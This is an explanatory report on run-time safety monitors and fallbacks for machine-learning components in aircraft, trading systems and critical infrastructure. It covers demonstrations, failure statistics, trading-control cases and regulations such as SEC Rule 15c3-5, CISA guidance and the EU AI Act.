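*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace in which a neural network had the same task as TaxiNet. Three conventional programs separately estimated the aircraft's distance from the center line, one by satellite positioning, one by detecting the painted line in images, and one by adding up measured accelerations. A selector picked the estimate with the highest confidence, and another program then commanded "normal", "slow" or "halt", depending on where the aircraft was and where it would stop if it braked.

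The "slow" command gives the network time to correct itself. In the table above, halving the speed moves the latest switch at 10 degrees from 0.9 to 5.0 meters. Slowing down also avoids some unnecessary stops on a runway, where another aircraft may be about to land.

The engineers deliberately trained the network badly to produce failures. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. The project's page, Assured Autonomy, calls the fault a "simulated defect" and says the demonstration used a Boeing taxiing system.

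The demonstration shows that the design can work, but Cofer doesn't report the number of runs, the failure rate, or whether the runs took place on an aircraft or in a simulator. The chosen fault also suited the monitors, because unfamiliar light doesn't affect satellite positioning. Cofer raises the harder question of whether engineers can always build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They can on a taxiway, because a monitor can check whether the aircraft is on the pavement by measuring distance.

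*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration involving collision avoidance. A neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a route around an intruding aircraft. The monitor predicted where both routes and the intruder would lead, assessed the separation and selected a plan. The tests included a moving storm and a deliberately defective network. A mathematical analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network had found real defects, cases in which the network did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

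*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest results from real flights. It describes a monitor flown in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The monitor repeatedly simulates a backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn, and measures how close that maneuver would come to a limit. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's, gradually raising the backup's share from 0 to 1 as the margin shrinks. The pilot tried to fly through a ceiling, a floor and an invisible fence, and to pull more than the permitted 4 g.

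Singletary and colleagues report that all 14 tests succeeded. The position and altitude limits held, but the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft responded to commands slightly late. To enforce a strict limit, engineers would have to lower the threshold by the size of the overshoot. The tests used a human pilot, not a learned controller. A pilot who tries to break the limits is a demanding test, but a learned controller might fail in ways that a person wouldn't think of, such as reversing a command many times a second.

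### Missed faults and false alarms

A monitor measures the state with some error, so any threshold will miss some real dangers and stop some harmless runs. Suppose the aircraft is normally 1 meter off the line and must halt if it is actually 5 meters off. The monitor's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 meter, and the network drifts dangerously in 10 of 10,000 taxi runs. If each run is judged on a single reading, the results are as follows.

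| Monitor halts at a reading of | Dangerous drifts missed | Unnecessary halts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1.6 | 13 |
| 3 m | 0.2 | 227 |
| 2 m | 0.01 | 1,585 |

Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 meters prevents about 1.4 missed drifts and causes 214 extra halts. That is worthwhile if a missed drift is more than about 160 times as bad as an unnecessary halt. Lowering it further, to 2 meters, is worthwhile only if a missed drift is more than about 6,300 times as bad.

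Nesti and colleagues rightly say that a missed fault is more dangerous than a false alarm, but false alarms cause a second problem. At the middle threshold, 96 percent of halts are unnecessary, and people who see that for a month tend to look for a way to turn the monitor off. Uber added its one-second braking delay because it feared false alarms.

Better measurement helps more than a better threshold. If the standard deviation falls to half a meter, a threshold of 3 meters gives about 0.3 unnecessary halts in 10,000 runs and misses almost nothing. Engineers can also require several alarming readings in a row, as the train's half-second rule did. But each extra reading lengthens τ, so the monitor has to switch at a smaller offset.

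### Causes that defeat both

The strongest argument for a monitor is that an accident requires both the network and the monitor to fail, so their failure rates multiply. If the network fails dangerously in one run in 1,000 and the monitor misses one failure in 100, an accident should occur once in 100,000 runs. This is true only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network fails than at other times.

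Suppose 5 percent of the network's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as fog on a lens they share. The monitor then misses that 5 percent plus 1 percent of the rest, or 5.95 percent, and accidents become about six times as frequent, at about one in 17,000. Making the monitor ten times as good at catching the other failures would improve that only to about one in 20,000, so the money would be better spent on a different sensor for the monitor.

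Identical backups don't protect against a fault in the software they share. The UK flight-plan adapter's backup ran the same code as the primary and stopped for the same reason. According to *GURU* (2026), software faults common to every identical copy are also the main concern about shared-cause failures in digital controls at nuclear plants. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to the correlated faults of learned components, and recommends combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

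Writing separate versions divides the available effort, though. Foo reports a simple model in which a program of complexity *C*, built with effort *E*, works with probability e^(−*C*/*E*). With *C* = 1 and *E* = 10, one team's program works 90 percent of the time. If three teams each get a third of that effort, each team's program works 74 percent of the time, and a majority vote among the three is right only 83 percent of the time, even if their mistakes are independent. A perfect check that picked out a correct answer whenever at least one program produced it would raise that to 98 percent. The model is crude and no real check is perfect, but it explains why Sha prefers putting effort into a simple core and a good check over writing more versions.

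The monitors in Cofer's taxiing demonstration were deliberately diverse but not fully independent. The satellite monitor sometimes took a new starting position from the vision monitor, and the inertial monitor started from whichever of the other two was better. Glare on wet pavement that looked like a painted line could cause errors in both the network and the vision monitor, and those errors could then spread to the other monitors. All the monitors would also be wrong about the runway's edge if the runway database gave the wrong width.

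### Hard limits on trading orders

A stockbroker can use a much simpler monitor than an aircraft, because an order has a price and a size before it has any effect. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check every order automatically before it gets there. The controls have to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must control the checks itself and review them at least once a year. The rule makes no distinction between orders from a person, a written program and a neural network, so nobody has to understand the sender in order to apply the limit. (The SEC brought its first case under this rule against Knight Capital.)

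The European Union's 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading goes further. It requires limits on price, order value, order volume and the number of messages. A throttle must disable an algorithm after a set number of repeated executions until a person switches it back on. Firms must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and their real-time alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event. Someone designated by senior management must authorize each new algorithm and each substantial update.

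A limit is weaker if the sender can dismiss it. In a case that involved no learned component, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell shares worth $58 million on May 2, 2022, but entered 58 million in the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. The order system created a basket worth $444 billion, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the firm in 2024. Hard limits blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a program that sells large orders in small slices, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the order.

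The system had displayed 711 warnings in a pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss the whole list without scrolling through it. The Financial Conduct Authority criticized the design of the window, the slow handling of later alerts, and the lack of a hard limit that would have rejected the entire basket. Such a limit would have been easy to set, because the mistaken basket was more than 7,000 times the intended size. A ceiling of $1 billion would have stopped it and still allowed a trade 17 times as large as the intended one.

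The ceiling has to apply before the program divides the order, because each slice may look ordinary. The European rules also let a firm send a blocked order, but only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff have verified it and a designated person has authorized it. This is a useful model for overrides in other fields because it requires a second person with a different job.

Order limits do not stop a model from making many normal-sized trades for the wrong reason. In January 2025 the SEC settled a case with Two Sigma, an American investment manager that trades on the forecasts of computer models. The SEC found that staff could change certain parameters of live models in a database without approval. Employees had recognized the weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not correct it until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen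 models, which led the firm to make investments it would not otherwise have made. Some clients did better as a result and others did worse. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to harmed clients and paid $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings.

The failure was in change control, and it would have been the same for a model with hand-written formulas. The danger is greater for a learned component because its parameters determine almost all of its behavior. A checksum, a short code calculated from all of a model's parameters, could have protected the receiving system. The receiver rejects the forecast if the code does not match that of the approved version, without anyone having to judge whether the new parameters are better.

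### Guidance for critical infrastructure

Power stations, waterworks and factories run on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight US and foreign partner agencies published advice on connecting AI to these computers, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Several of its recommendations directly concern the boundary between AI and operational technology.

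- Operators should set thresholds at which a process returns to non-AI control, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety standard, and should have a way to revert to traditional automation or manual control.
- They should test AI for delay and compatibility, because it may not meet the timing requirements of older equipment.
- They should limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and add points at which a safety threshold or a second sensor calls for human intervention.
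- They should know in which states the AI fails, and compare its false alarms with how often real faults occur.
- They should keep records of the AI's inputs and outputs, and add its failure to their emergency procedures, including how to bypass or replace it.

CISA adds that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. It also prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back in. Leaving out that connection removes one path for an attacker and means that a bad output can reach the equipment only through some other channel.

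CISA's advice on fallbacks is sound but incomplete. It warns that staff may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, which is a problem if manual control is the fallback. A threshold also needs a time limit. In the taxiing example, "return to manual control when performance is poor" would be useless if the person needed ten seconds to take over and only one was available. CISA leaves such numbers to each operator, which is reasonable for a document that covers systems from dams to traffic lights, but an operator could nominally follow every recommendation and still switch too late.

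The guidance is voluntary. CISA notes that existing international AI standards mostly concern office and internet systems, so operators have few detailed standards to use instead.

IEC 61508 is the main general standard for electronic safety systems. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults, except in the least demanding safety functions. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is more flexible and sorts uses of AI partly by how much they can affect a safety function. An AI component separate enough to have no effect on the function needs the least scrutiny. Sha's first requirement is for a similar separation, in which faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part.

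### Aviation and weapons

The aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing rules for aircraft systems that contain machine learning before most of those products exist. They have worked for years on a joint process standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *GURU*, from November 2026, still lists it as in development.

Cofer (2023) outlines an earlier draft, which began with the requirements of the surrounding system. Developers were to use these to define the operating conditions and the training data. They then had to show that the trained model behaves sensibly between its training examples, under small disturbances and near the edge of its operating conditions. Finally, they had to confirm that the version installed on the aircraft's computer kept the properties of the trained one. The first and last steps concern the interface most, because they would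 require developers to identify what the receiving system needs and to check delay and compatibility on the real hardware. The final text may differ.

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked developers to state the operating conditions and to monitor whether inputs and outputs stay within set boundaries. In November 2025 it made its first formal proposal for general AI requirements. By September 2026 it was moving toward requirements for particular fields of aviation, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). Cofer expects the first approvals to go to components whose failure would do little harm, or to small networks that take a few numbers as input. Vision networks, which cause most of the difficulty at handoffs, will probably be the last to be approved for the most critical roles.

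The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other conditions its commander intended, or else to stop or prompt the operator for input. The display must be understandable to trained operators, give clear feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The crew of the *Gettysburg* lacked clear feedback on status when their identification equipment was faulty. The director who ordered "ready" in 2003 was caught out by something like a lack of clear switching procedures.

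The directive also requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But it exempts systems that operators supervise and that defend a manned base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to handle. Patriot in automatic mode would seem to qualify. The exemption covers only the senior review, so the testing and display requirements still apply. It is understandable because a base under missile attack can't wait, but the best-documented shootdowns of friendly aircraft come from this kind of system.

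The EU AI Act exempts military systems and leaves aircraft mostly to aviation law, but it covers AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must document how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, and tell the user how accurate the system is and what foreseeable circumstances could reduce that accuracy. Component suppliers must agree in writing what information they will give the provider. These duties correspond to the gaps that Lewis and colleagues found in their interviews. For systems that keep learning in use, the act also requires measures against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

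### What the rules require

| Rule | Stated assumptions | Limits on output | Fallback | Renewed approval after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | No | Yes, on price, size and credit | Rejects the order | No, but a yearly review of the controls |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Partly, through testing | Yes, plus limits on messages and repetition | Cancels all orders | Yes, for substantial updates |
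| CISA guidance (voluntary) | Partly, as known failure states | Recommended | Recommended, to older automation or manual control | Recommends validation, not a formal approval |
| EASA guidance and proposals | Yes, as operating conditions | Yes, as monitored boundaries | Depends on the safety assessment | Through the normal approval of design changes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, as conditions of the engagement | Yes, in time and area | Stops or asks the operator | Retesting, including after changes due to learning |
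| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Yes, as purpose and known limits | No fixed limits | A way to stop, and possibly a backup plan | Yes, for substantial changes that were not planned in advance |

The financial rules set firm limits but do little to make firms state their assumptions, and the aviation rules do nearly the opposite. This partly reflects what each field can measure. A broker can reject a $444 billion order without knowing why anybody sent it, while no single number makes a steering command unacceptable. But some of the difference is habit, since a trading firm could state the conditions under which its selling rule makes sense, and a railway could put a hard limit on how long its adapter may report "clear" without a new image.

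None of these rules limits the number of consecutive errors, which determined whether the car in the lane-keeping example stayed in its lane. The rules mostly place duties on whoever builds or operates the AI. The owner of the older system may have no duty to document its unwritten assumptions, which only the owner can recover.

Cofer (2020) describes an industry standard for drones, ASTM F3269, whose developers hope that regulators will let a company update a learned component without certifying the vehicle again, as long as a verified monitor bounds its behavior. This is attractive because the monitor's proof does not depend on the network, but an update to the network can still increase the risk. If an update raises the number of dangerous drifts from 10 to 100 in 10,000 taxi runs, the monitor with a threshold of 3 meters works as before but misses 2.3 drifts instead of 0.2. Companies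 that want this freedom should therefore have to state how often their monitor may intervene, count the interventions after each update, and return to the old version or seek approval again if the count exceeds the limit.
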